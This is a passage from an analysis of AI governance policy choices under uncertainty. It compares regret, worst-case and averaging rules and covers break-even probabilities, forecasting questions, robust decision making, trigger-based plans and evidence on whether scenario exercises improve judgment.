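The least-regret choice moves from staged duties to licensing. Ministers don't adopt emergency powers, which tie for the largest regret, but proposing them still changes what ministers do. Zachary calls this property of the regret rule dubious and somewhat illogical. An adviser who wanted licensing could exploit it by proposing an extreme measure that nobody would accept. The measure would have to score above 8 in take-off to work, so a sceptical colleague should check the score of 9 carefully.

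The worst-case rule also fails because its choice can depend on benefits that no policy affects. Suppose a take-off also brings medical advances worth 10 points under every policy. The take-off scores become 10, 15 and 12, and the worst cases become 7 for light rules, 3 for licensing and 6 for staged duties. The choice moves from licensing to light rules. Averages and regrets don't have this problem, because adding the same bonus to every option leaves the differences between them unchanged.

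British energy officials have faced a similar problem in a real spending decision. Each year the national electricity operator, NESO, uses the least-regret rule to recommend how much generating capacity the government should secure. The rule compares the cost to consumers of a shortage with the cost of building unneeded plants. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) explains that NESO now relies more on simulations and includes fewer separate scenarios in the regret calculation. To keep its advice for 2027/28 as cautious as before, NESO added 0.4 gigawatts to the calculated result, for a total of 5.0 gigawatts.

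The expert panel supported this ad hoc adjustment but wanted a formal basis for future ones. The method matters because the government acts on its results. In a July letter, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (2026) accepted the recommended target of 41.4 gigawatts for 2030/31. This field has decades of demand data, and its rule still needed correcting by hand when the list of scenarios got shorter, so an AI ministry should expect to make such corrections too.

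### Why no rule passes every test

The mathematician John Milnor tested the candidate decision rules against a list of reasonable conditions, first in a RAND memorandum, *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), and then in a 1954 paper, which showed that no rule meets them all. Three of the conditions correspond to the changes above.

| Condition | Equal weights | Best worst case | Hurwicz | Least regret |
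|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a scenario into identical copies changes nothing | Fails | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Adding an option doesn't reorder the others | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| An equal bonus for every option in one scenario changes nothing | Meets | Fails | Fails | Meets |

No rule can satisfy all of these conditions. Suppose two options score (5, 3) and (4, 4) in two scenarios. Under the bonus condition, adding or subtracting the same amount from both options' scores in one scenario doesn't change their ranking. Officials can therefore subtract 4 from both scores in the first scenario and 3 from both in the second, which leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are mirror images, and without probabilities there is no reason to prefer either, so the options must tie. Moving a point from one scenario to another never changes an option's rank, so only its total score matters.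 This means that a rule must use equal weights if it meets the bonus condition, treats the scenarios alike, ranks options consistently, respects dominance and ignores irrelevant options. But equal weights fail the splitting condition.

The bonus condition may be too strong. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, reaches a similar result without it, using a proof that requires only three options.

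| Option | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2a | Scenario 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before scenario 2 was split, A scored (2, 1) and B scored (1, 2). They tied because they had the same scores in a different order, and if splitting a scenario doesn't change the ranking, they still tie. B and C tie for the same reason, so A and C must tie too. But C scores at least as well as A in every scenario and better in scenario 2a, so C dominates A and should win.

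Critics reject equal weights because the resulting ranking depends on how someone divides the future into scenarios. Gustafsson concludes that this objection applies equally to any rule that satisfies dominance and the other conditions in the proof. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) sets out a related theorem, originally due to Hurwicz. If a rule ranks options consistently, treats scenarios alike, satisfies a weak form of dominance and gives the same ranking when a scenario is split, it can depend only on each option's best and worst scores.

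Officials could decide which condition they are most willing to give up. The TU Delft slides place the most importance on added options, less on bonuses and none on splitting, and so favour equal weights. An AI governance body would find equal weights harder to accept, because its scenario team decides how many scenarios to write and often changes the number.

Gustafsson considers settling the number of scenarios by counting two as separate only if some possible option would turn out differently in them. The two take-off narratives would pass this test, since breaking up the leading company would matter more in one than in the other. But with enough imagination, somebody can find such an option for almost any pair, and Gustafsson expects the number of scenarios to explode.

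Taking a majority vote across the three rules (equal weights, worst case and least regret) doesn't help much either. With the original three policies, staged duties beat each of the others by two votes to one. When emergency powers are added as an option, licensing wins at least two of the three votes against every other policy. In some other tables, the vote produces a cycle in which the first option beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

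Despite these problems, the rules can still expose a fragile choice, and a policy that wins under several rules and several ways of dividing the scenarios has some evidence in its favour. But a minister who hears that "the analysis" favours staged duties should ask which rule the analysts used and whether they chose it before they saw the scores.

### The break-even probability

Officials who won't put probabilities on their scenarios, for fear that the likeliest one becomes the plan, can still work out which probabilities would change their decision. Let p be the probability of take-off, and suppose for now that slow and continued progress are equally likely. Each then has a probability of (1 − p)/2, and the average scores are

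light rules: 8(1 − p)

licensing: 3.5(1 − p) + 5p = 3.5 + 1.5p

staged duties: 6(1 − p) + 2p = 6 − 4p.

Light rules and licensing have the same average when 8 − 8p = 3.5 + 1.5p, which gives p = 4.5/9.5, or about 0.47. Light rules have the best average below that value, and licensing has the best average above it. Staged duties come close to the best average near that value but never have the best average themselves.

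The officials no longer have to agree on the probability of take-off. If they accept the scores and judge policies by their averages, an official who puts it at 5% and one who puts it at 40% can both support light rules. They need to debate the probability only if someone thinks it might be above 47%, and then only to decide whether it is.

The method also handles the changes that caused problems for the other rules. Splitting take-off into two stories makes no difference, because their probabilities still add up to p. Adding an option can't reorder the existing ones, though the new option may win. With emergency powers on the list, light rules lose their lead to emergency powers instead of licensing, at almost the same point (8/17 instead of 9/19).

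The assumption that slow and continued progress are equally likely needs checking, especially since evidence from 2026 counts against slow progress. The next table shows the results for the original three options if officials divide the remaining probability differently.

| If take-off doesn't happen | Light rules lead | Staged duties lead | Licensing leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is certainly slow | p below 0.55 | Never | p above 0.55 |
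| Slow and continued are equally likely | p below 0.47 | Never | p above 0.47 |
| Progress certainly continues | p below 0.33 | p from 0.33 to 0.40 | p above 0.40 |

Light rules have the best average if the probability of take-off is below one in three, and licensing does if it is above about 55%, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between continued and slow progress. Between those figures, the officials also need to estimate how likely slow progress is. Staged duties have the best average only if continued progress is more than three times as likely as slow progress, and even then only for a narrow range of take-off probabilities.

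If slow and continued progress are equally likely, staged duties, the least-regret choice, never have the best average, whatever the probability of take-off. A minister might still choose them to limit the worst disappointment, and could defend that openly. But it would be wrong to present this choice as avoiding a view on the odds, because another option has a better average under most estimates of them.

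### What the scores hide

The break-even figure is only as reliable as the nine scores behind it, and officials may find those as hard to agree on as the probabilities. The size of the gaps between scores has to be meaningful, because it can determine which policy leads. Suppose officials are sure only of the order, and somebody changes the two highest scores from 9 and 7 to 7 and 6.5. Every score in the table keeps its rank, but light rules now total 13.5 and fall behind staged duties, which total 14. A team that rates policies as "useful" or "of little use" can look for dominance and compare worst cases, but it cannot meaningfully calculate averages or regrets.

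A single score also combines gains and losses that fall on different people. The score of 9 for light rules in the slow scenario might consist of large profits for developers, cheaper services for most of the public and a few serious injuries from untested medical software. Whoever assigned the score decided how many points each of these was worth, and the injured people might have weighed them differently.

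The people doing the scoring have interests too. The expert panel on electricity noted that NESO would share the blame for a blackout but pays nothing when the country buys too much capacity, so it could be expected to favour buying more. The panel had no evidence that NESO had substantially exploited its position. The electricity calculation also uses published prices for buying too little capacity and for buying too much, although both are more than ten years old, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero report. An AI regulator has no such prices. The public will remember a disaster it failed to prevent, but few people will hear about a useful product that licensing kept off the market.

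That bias can act as a hidden probability, even when a regulator can truthfully say it gave every scenario equal weight. Suppose the regulator counts results in the slow and continued scenarios at half their value because it gets little credit for them. Light rules then total 8, licensing 8.5 and staged duties 8, so licensing ranks first. These totals are half of those in the table with two take-off scenarios, since halving the value of two scenarios affects the ranking in the same way as doubling the weight on the third.

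Irreversible harm creates the largest distortion. Scoring light rules at 0 in take-off puts the result on the same scale as the others, as if a few good years could offset it. They could offset a two-year delay in cheaper software, but not mass deaths or an AI system that nobody can shut down. If officials lower the score from 0 to −10 and keep the other assumptions, light rules lose their lead when the probability of take-off reaches 14%, and staged duties lead from there to 45%. At −100, light rules lose their lead at about 2%. Disagreement about how bad the worst outcome would be can therefore matter more than disagreement about whether take-off has a 20% or a 40% chance.

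The date at which officials score the policies matters for the same reason. Convergence Analysis points out that a steady 1% annual chance of an existential catastrophe adds up to about 63% over a century. A policy that holds the risk at that level would look successful in a table that stops in 2030. The group also warns against scoring policies only by how much they reduce the risk from AI, since advanced AI might help people deal with other dangers.

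Finally, the table assumes the government decides only once. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* stresses that real planners decide over time, and that each decision opens or closes later options. A government with staged duties already has inspectors and reporting rules, and could probably move to licensing within a year or two if progress sped up. A government with light rules would have to start from nothing in the middle of a take-off, and it couldn't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. None of the nine scores reflects this advantage of staged duties.

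## What can be added so that a choice can be made?

A government can usually learn more before making a final choice. It can commission forecasts of which scenario is becoming more likely, use a computer to test a policy in thousands of futures instead of five, or adopt a plan that changes when an agreed event occurs. Forecasts require questions with checkable answers, computer testing requires equations, and the plan requires someone with a duty to act when the event occurs.

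### Forecasts tied to scenarios

Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) argued in *A Better Crystal Ball*, first published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, that scenarios give too wide a view for anyone to act on, while a single forecast covers too little of the future to guide a strategy. They proposed linking the two with clusters of short-range questions. RAND, for example, had written four futures for China in 2050, from triumph to implosion. Nobody can usefully forecast which one will come true, but forecasters can estimate how likely it is that Chinese growth will exceed 10% in a given year, or that China will soon control a particular island that Taiwan holds. If most forecasts in a cluster move towards the triumphant future, a government has reason to review its strategy before any of the events happens.

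Each question must be precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. The questions should also differ, so that one misleading sign doesn't determine the conclusion.

RAND and the forecasting website Metaculus developed a procedure along these lines, called Integrated Strategic Forecasting. It has five steps:

1. Agree with the decision-maker on the issue, the time horizon and who will use the results.
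2. Write scenarios, break them down into drivers and then into signals (early signs that a driver is moving one way), and turn the signals into questions. Keep the questions whose answers are worth most.
3. Arrange the questions on a map that shows which driver each one belongs to.
4. Collect forecasts, feed them back into the scenarios, and re-examine the breakdown when an answer contradicts an important assumption.
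5. Brief policymakers in time for their planning cycle, then repeat.

RAND illustrates the breakdown with a decision about NATO forces in Poland. This decision leads to the question of whether Russia will invade a Baltic state by 2027, and then to how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces after fighting in Ukraine ends.

Another example starts with the question of how the AI landscape will change now that companies sell AI agents as desktop products. A regulator might write one scenario in which people let agents run their affairs and another in which a series of expensive mistakes discourages them. The invented entries below show how the regulator could turn these scenarios into something that can be forecast.

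| Driver | Signal | Question |
|---|---|---|
| How far people let agents act alone | Banks accept payments that agents make | Will a large British bank let customers' AI agents make payments without approval of each one by 30 June 2027? |
| How much harm agents cause | Regulators begin to punish companies | Will the UK's data protection regulator fine a company over data that an AI agent exposed by 31 December 2027? |
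| Who supplies the agents | Open-weight agents catch up | Will an open-weight model score within five points of the best closed model on a named test on 31 March 2027? |

A regulator could write hundreds of these, so it needs a way to choose. The value of an answer is the average improvement in the decision if officials learn the answer before they decide. In the earlier choice between light rules, licensing and staged duties, licensing overtook light rules once the probability of a take-off passed 47%. Suppose an official puts that probability at 40%, and a question will come out "yes" with an 80% chance if a take-off is coming and a 20% chance if not. A yes would raise the official's estimate to 73% and justify licensing, while a no would lower it to 14% and justify light rules. Without the answer, the best policy scores 4.80 on average. With it, the average is

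0.44 × 4.59 + 0.56 × 6.86 = 5.86,

where 0.44 and 0.56 are the chances of a yes and a no. The answer is therefore worth 1.06 points.

| Starting probability of take-off | Chance of "yes" with and without take-off | Probability after yes | Probability after no | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80%, 20% | 73% | 14% | 1.06 |
| 40% | 60%, 40% | 50% | 31% | 0.12 |
| 5% | 80%, 20% | 17% | 1% | 0 |

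The question in the last row is the same as in the first, but it is worthless to an official who starts at 5%, because neither answer would change the policy. An answer that arrives after the decision is also worthless.

Forecasts can help before the answer is known. In the first row, the official implicitly expects a yes with a 44% chance. If forecasters later put it at 60%, the probability of take-off becomes

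0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.14 ≈ 0.49,

which is just enough to switch to licensing. The arithmetic assumes that the official has correctly judged how strongly the question bears on a take-off. Forecasters can build up a track record on the question itself, but hardly on that link, so the weakest number in the calculation is the one that nobody scores.

### A set that does carry weights

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, written for European decision-makers, assigns probabilities to whole futures. Over 36 months, it gives a 5% chance to a plateau, 50% to continued progress at the recent pace and 45% to accelerated progress. This is possible because the three futures differ only in how fast AI improves, so they exclude one another and roughly cover the range. This also means they leave out politics and society's response, and the institute calls them projections rather than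 full scenarios.

The boundaries between the projections are loose. Software development becomes "substantially automated" under continued progress, while AI begins to contribute meaningfully to AI research under accelerated progress. Two people could watch the same three years and disagree about which projection had come true, so a forecaster couldn't be scored fairly on either.

Such weights produce a decision, but not a very stable one. The next table applies them to the invented scores for the three policies, treating a plateau as the slow scenario and acceleration as a take-off. It then moves a few points from acceleration to continued progress.

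| Plateau, continued, accelerated | Light rules | Licensing | Staged duties | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50%, 45% | 3.95 | 4.40 | 4.20 | Licensing |
| 5%, 55%, 40% | 4.30 | 4.35 | 4.40 | Staged duties |
| 5%, 60%, 35% | 4.65 | 4.30 | 4.60 | Light rules |

Each policy ranks first once as the probability of accelerated AI progress varies within a range of ten percentage points, and no panel of experts can estimate that probability so precisely. A minister who sees only the first row would think that the weights had determined the best policy.

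The institute relies less on its weights than this example does. It recommends 19 measures under every projection and lists 12 others that depend on which projection comes true, and it advises readers to revisit the assumptions every year.

### How good are the forecasts?

AI forecasters are good at short-range questions and have become cheap. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is well within chance (p = 0.935), down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The bots still vary a good deal in quality, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result against superforecasters,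 the people with the best records. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

A governance body used to need thousands of dollars and several weeks to have a team of superforecasters work on its problem. It can now ask an AI system, and RAND has built one for its own method. The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* reports that RAND's system, without classified information or human vetting, estimated a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. One outcome can't show whether that was a good estimate. That takes many forecasts, a requirement that is hard to meet in AI policy.

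The first problem is how far ahead forecasters can predict accurately. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead did as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. But a regulator designing its powers for 2032 needs to look about five years ahead, and Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best forecasters come closer and closer to guessing over horizons of three to five years.

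Rare events are hard for a different reason, which is that a forecaster can underestimate them without the record showing it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 30 unrelated disasters, when the true chance of each is 3%. There is a 40% chance that none of them happens (0.97³⁰), and the record then looks perfect. Yet a regulator who relied on the 1% figure would have underestimated the expected damage by a factor of three. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, an October 2026 report on about a million resolved forecasts, describes the forecasts as generally accurate but systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

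AI progress has also been unusually hard to forecast. Sarma and colleagues report that in an experiment from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The experts improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven prize problems in mathematics, that year. The AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November. Even with good forecasters, about one in 20 events given a 5% chance will happen. But most of the misses over four years have been underestimates, so an official should probably adjust such forecasts towards faster progress.

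Officials also want to know what a policy would change, which they can't learn from an ordinary forecast, such as how likely a severe AI incident is if Britain introduces licensing. Britain might introduce licensing because smaller incidents had already alarmed ministers, in which case licensing and severe incidents would go together even if licences prevented harm. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters were significantly worse at conditional questions about a year ago, and that experts still rated them below top superforecasters. Researchers are now testing causal forecasts in a strategy game where, unlike ministers introducing a licensing law, they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

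Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than producing them. For AI governance, that seems right for forecasts of the next year but too optimistic for forecasts of the next five years.

### Thousands of computed futures

Robust decision making does not require an agreed forecast. Researchers at RAND developed it. Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006) describes an early book-length account by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, who wanted to combine narrative scenarios with quantitative methods. Popper later applied the approach to security policy in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (2022).

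Analysts first list the uncertain factors, the available policies, the results that count as failure, and the relationships that connect them. They turn the relationships into a computer model and run every policy under thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors, sampled evenly across the plausible ranges. They are looking for the conditions in which a policy fails, so they don't yet need to know how likely each future is.

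A toy version of the British licence triggered by computing power illustrates the procedure. One factor is the percentage of British AI use that runs on downloaded open-weight models. The other is how quickly dangerous models become cheaper to train, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 100 (the fastest plausible fall). Suppose the licence works against either problem alone but fails when the two figures add up to more than 120. It then fails in about 3,200 of 10,000 futures spread evenly across both ranges.

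A search program now looks for what those failures have in common. One widely used program, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a box that contains every future. It trims a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures in the box, and repeats this many times. Analysts judge a box by two figures:

coverage = failures in the box / all failures

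density = failures in the box / all futures in the box.

| Both factors above | Futures in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 100% | 50% |
| 40 | 3,600 | 2,800 | 88% | 78% |
| 60 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 50% | 100% |

The large box catches every failure but includes as many successes, while the small one contains only failures but misses half of them. Analysts have to choose between them, and they usually want a box that officials can describe in a sentence. "Most firms download their models, and training is getting much cheaper" is also a scenario, but the analysts derived it from the policy's weaknesses instead of writing it beforehand, which is the main advantage over a set of five scenarios. An even spread of combinations would also include futures with both wide access and safe systems, which the British set lacks.

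The analysts then compare policies inside and outside the box. Suppose the alternative is a set of duties for companies that host or use open-weight models. These duties fail in futures where downloaded models make up less than 30% of use, because they reach too little of the market.

| Policy | Failures in the 1,600 futures where both factors exceed 60 | Failures in the other 8,400 |
|---|---|---|
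| Licence | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Duties on hosts and users | 0 | 3,000 |

The totals, 3,200 and 3,000, are nearly equal and of little use to officials, because they depend on how the analysts spread the futures. The breakdown is more useful. If officials want the lowest chance of failure, they should prefer the duties once they think the box has more than a one in seven chance of coming true. They can debate that probability or ask forecasters to estimate it. They can also redesign the policy to include both measures. If either measure is enough to prevent failure when it works, this would leave only about 50 failures, but it would require running two systems. The analysts would then look for the weaknesses of the combined policy.

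Some weighting remains, because the one-in-seven figure treats all futures within each group as equally likely. The figure would change if the analysts measured training costs on a different scale. They can check how much it depends on this assumption by repeating the calculation with several other spreads, which is easier than repeating a two-day workshop.

### Where would the equations come from?

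The licence fails above 120 because the example assumes it does. A real model would need an equation for how firms choose between closed and open models, another for how developers respond to a licence, and more for jobs, crime and politics. Climate modellers can build on physics, but Sarma and colleagues say that AI researchers lack any model with validated parameters that leads from technical capability to changes in society.

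Even the first link is uncertain. A randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, while an IBM study of 669 people found productivity gains that were unevenly spread. Those tools are long out of date, which is part of the problem, because by the time researchers have measured an effect well enough to put it in an equation, companies are using different tools.

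Running a model 10,000 times doesn't help if its structure is wrong, because every run uses the same equations with different numbers. If the model leaves out the possibility that voters turn against AI after an accident, no run will include it. Analysts can build several rival models, and they should be suspicious of a policy that looks robust in only one. Governance bodies that borrow a common model to save money would also share its errors and omissions.

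The method therefore suits some AI questions much better than others. A regulator could probably model how many inspectors it needs for different numbers of new systems, or how long a computing threshold will last as training gets cheaper, because it can count most of those things. A model of how AI companions affect family life, or how superintelligence affects the balance of power, would need such wide ranges to reflect the uncertainty that nearly every policy would fail somewhere within them. A written scenario would serve those subjects just as well and cost less.

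### Plans with triggers

A staged plan starts with measures that make sense now and sets out in advance the triggers, meaning observable events or measurements, that would lead the government to change them. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers, such as AI systems autonomously completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. They say that after either, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind scenarios in which advanced AI arrives late.

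They also match the type of evidence to the type of policy. Security measures should take effect when somebody demonstrates a dangerous capability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before it goes on sale. Help for workers can wait for observed effects on jobs and wages, but governments must build the systems to deliver it beforehand, because new benefit schemes and retraining capacity take years to set up. Support for research should continue whatever the timeline.

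A working trigger can greatly improve the results of staged duties. In the earlier table, staged duties scored 6 in the slow and continued scenarios and only 2 in a take-off. Suppose a trigger lets the government move to licensing in time to raise that 2 to a 4. If slow and continued progress are equally likely, staged duties never have the best average without the trigger, but with it they do whenever the probability of take-off is between 33% and 71%. If the trigger works only half the time, the range shrinks to between 40% and 56%.

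### Has either trigger been met?

Sarma and colleagues don't define "multiweek", but two ordinary working weeks come to 80 hours. METR's measure, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, was 12 hours in February 2026. If it kept doubling every three months, it would have reached 96 hours by November. If it doubled every seven months, it would be about 29 hours, and the 80-hour mark would be about ten months away. These are extrapolations, and a manager is unlikely to say that a system "can complete" projects it fails half the time. The first trigger is therefore close and may have been met, depending on the required success rate, which is unspecified.

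The second is harder to judge. The appliedAI Institute reports that Anthropic's Claude Code writes about 90% of the company's code. If programming is 40% of the work of AI research, that automates 36% of it. If programming is 60%, the figure is 54%, and the trigger has been met. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled also suggests that it may have been met, because a team working through tasks one after another would finish in half the time if half the work were done instantly. But research tasks aren't all done one after another, and experiments also have to wait for computing power. Sarma and colleagues add that automation may sometimes be needed just to keep progress at its current pace.

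Officials can act on the advice without first deciding whether either threshold has been met. Both measures have moved far enough that any plan that assumes late arrival deserves a review now.

But nobody has to carry out that review, because the two examples come from a research organisation's recommendations, which don't bind ministers or regulators. The developers hold the best data on research automation, and Sarma and colleagues expect them to hesitate to share it because of competitors and the regulation it might invite.

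The same RAND review warns against treating indicators as automatic "trip wires". AI has passed professional examinations and a series of supposedly difficult tests without any dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to set in advance, people dispute what they mean when the time comes, and the right response depends on circumstances. This warning is in tension with the call for explicit triggers. One way to reconcile the two is to have the trigger require a decision without specifying what that decision must be. For the British licence, that might look like this.

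| Part of the trigger | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Longest software project that AI completes without help in 80% of attempts |
| Who measures | Government testers, every three months, on unpublished tasks |
| Threshold | 20 hours |
| Who must act | A named minister |
| Duty | Within 60 days, tighten the licence or publish reasons for leaving it alone |

The threshold looks low because governments are slow. Suppose the danger begins at 160 hours, a working month, and a new law takes a year. Officials then have to start when the measure reaches

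160 / 2^(12/d),

where d is the number of months it takes to double. If it doubles every seven months, they can wait until about 49 hours. If it doubles every three months, they must start at 10, a level that METR's measure had already passed by February 2026. A trigger set at several weeks would therefore come too late for any measure that needs new legislation, though it could still activate powers that parliament had granted beforehand.

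An early trigger produces more false alarms, but requiring more than one indicator to agree can reduce them. Suppose each of three indicators independently has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If officials act on any one of them, they face a false alarm in 27% of years. If they wait for two out of three, that falls to about 3%, and they still detect about 90% of real changes. AI indicators tend to rise together, so the real gain would be smaller. Adding an economic indicator to a technical one should therefore help more than adding a second software test.

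### Do the numbers narrow attention again?

All of these additions bring back numbers, so they also bring back the planners' fear that managers will prepare only for the most likely future. Questions that forecasters can answer may be worse than weights in one respect, because they favour things that can be counted by a fixed date. A slow loss of public trust in government, for example, may never produce a clear yes or no.

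The appliedAI Institute's set shows how this can happen. Its 12 conditional measures are all meant for continued or accelerated progress, and none is specific to a plateau, because the institute regards a plateau as the minimum everyone must prepare for. But a plateau could cause its own problems, such as the market crash in Slow Burn, which faster progress might have prevented.

Scoblic and Tetlock reply that people confuse a vivid story with a likely one whether or not anyone supplies numbers, and that a varied cluster of precise questions gives them something to check the story against. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* likewise presents forecasting as a way to supplement scenario planning and other existing methods, not replace them.

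If officials stress-test a policy in every scenario before they see any forecasts, they will already have written down how it fails in the unlikely ones. Forecasts can then help them decide how much to spend on fixing each weakness. A 5% chance of a take-off may not justify licensing every developer, but it easily justifies finding out who has the legal power to shut down a data centre.

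## Do these exercises improve judgment or preparation?

People who run scenario exercises usually say they work. That could mean that the exercises change how participants think, change what their institution does, or leave the institution better off. Psychologists have run experiments to test the effect on participants' thinking. The evidence on what institutions do comes mostly from case histories, and hardly anyone has shown that the changes left them better off.

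Advocates often rely on success stories. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* recounts how a scenario convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations, but calls such examples anecdotal. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, argue that anecdotes can't show that a method works in general. Companies also have little reason to publicise exercises that produced no results. Comparisons between companies are also hard to interpret. One field study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point out that stronger firms may be more likely to use scenario planning.

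### Does it make people less sure of themselves?

Advocates mainly hope that scenarios will reduce overconfidence. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker had MBA students forecast quantities they cared about, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and give a range around each forecast. The students widened their ranges after working with scenarios. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast social trends over five decades, including the murder rate in Chicago. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group that had read none.

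These results conflict less than they seem, because the two experiments measured different things. A student who widens a forecast profit margin from "8% to 12%" to "5% to 15%" is less precise, but may well be more confident that the range contains the true figure. Schoemaker's students also knew more about their subjects, and that study had no control group, so some of them might have widened their ranges just from thinking about the question twice.

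Neither study shows that the students' judgment improved. If someone is 90% sure of each range, about nine in ten ranges should contain the true figure. Widening them helps a person whose ranges contain it only half the time, but it makes a person who already gets nine in ten underconfident.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied a different bias, framing bias, which leads people to choose differently when the same outcome is presented as a gain instead of a loss, for example as 90% of jobs saved or 10% of jobs lost. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias and had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional planning tools. This is encouraging because planners would otherwise use those tools. But the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people who have just worked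 through an elaborate method may overrate its benefits.

### Experts with real decisions

These participants were all students. Phadnis and colleagues studied experts in three workshops at US transport agencies, where the experts' views would inform actual plans for the next 30 years. The experts included company owners, transport executives and government planners. A few days before the workshop, each expert rated a list of possible investments, such as highways, rail lines and ports. They spent the morning on one scenario, then rated the investments again. In the afternoon they compared results across three or four scenarios and gave a final rating.

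Many experts changed their ratings, but their overall confidence barely changed. At a state transport department, 55% of the ratings changed in either the recommendation or the confidence behind it. At a port, 69% did, but average confidence only went from 81.1% to 81.4% because some experts became surer and others less sure.

Experts tended to change their ratings in the direction their scenario suggested. Of all the ratings that experts at the port changed after the morning session, 47% became more favourable and 53% less favourable. The favourable share rose to 63% when the expert's group had found the investment useful in its scenario, and the unfavourable share rose to 69% when the group had found it wasteful. Experts who had started out certain changed about half as many of their ratings as the average, partly because they couldn't become any more certain.

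At a federal agency, Phadnis and colleagues also asked how firmly the government should commit its money. The table shows the share of answers for each option.

| Option | Before the workshop | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commit to specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2. | 15% | 15% |
| 3. | 12% | 23% |
| 4. Set money aside for a type of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

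This is probably the most useful finding for a government, because scenario planners say they want to encourage flexibility. But the evidence is weaker than the number of answers suggests. The 351 pairs of answers came from 27 people, who each answered 13 questions. If each person's answers tended to move together, the study has closer to 27 observations than 351, and its statistical tests overstate the certainty. The questionnaire also described how flexible each option was, and participants had just spent a day discussing which investments would suit several futures, so some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

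None of the workshops had a control group, since the agencies wanted advice from everybody. People who answer the same questionnaire twice often give different answers even if nothing has happened in between, so nobody knows how many of the changes the scenarios caused. The link between ratings and scenarios is also partly circular, because each expert had voted on whether the investments were useful shortly before filling in the second questionnaire.

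The morning result is still a concern for workshops that give each group a single scenario, as the CISA workshop guide does. Participants may leave with a view of the policy that depends a good deal on the scenario they were given. Briefings can also influence the scenarios that participants write. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports a series of studies in which managers, executives and postgraduate students developed dramatically different scenarios after being given real but one-sided views of the business environment. An AI workshop that opens with a talk by a developer may therefore produce different scenarios from one that opens with a talk by a sceptical economist.

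### When every future starts to look likely

In experiments for the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock had political experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterward the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts also raised their estimates for events that never happened, which made their forecasts worse.

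The experts had made each path to Canada's break-up more vivid without making the others less vivid. Quebec might secede, for example, and Alberta might then drift towards the United States. As with the imagined Soviet invasion of Poland, each step gave a reason for the next, so the whole story felt more likely. Wright and Goodwin suggest that considering several competing chains of events may reduce overconfidence in any one of them, but participants in Tetlock's experiment who considered several chains came to judge all of them too likely.

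Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt themselves. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but the exercise misled them more, especially in their own fields. LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* adds that more detailed scenarios made the error worse. When Tetlock pointed out the contradiction, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise. LeCompte says there is limited evidence that accuracy fell.

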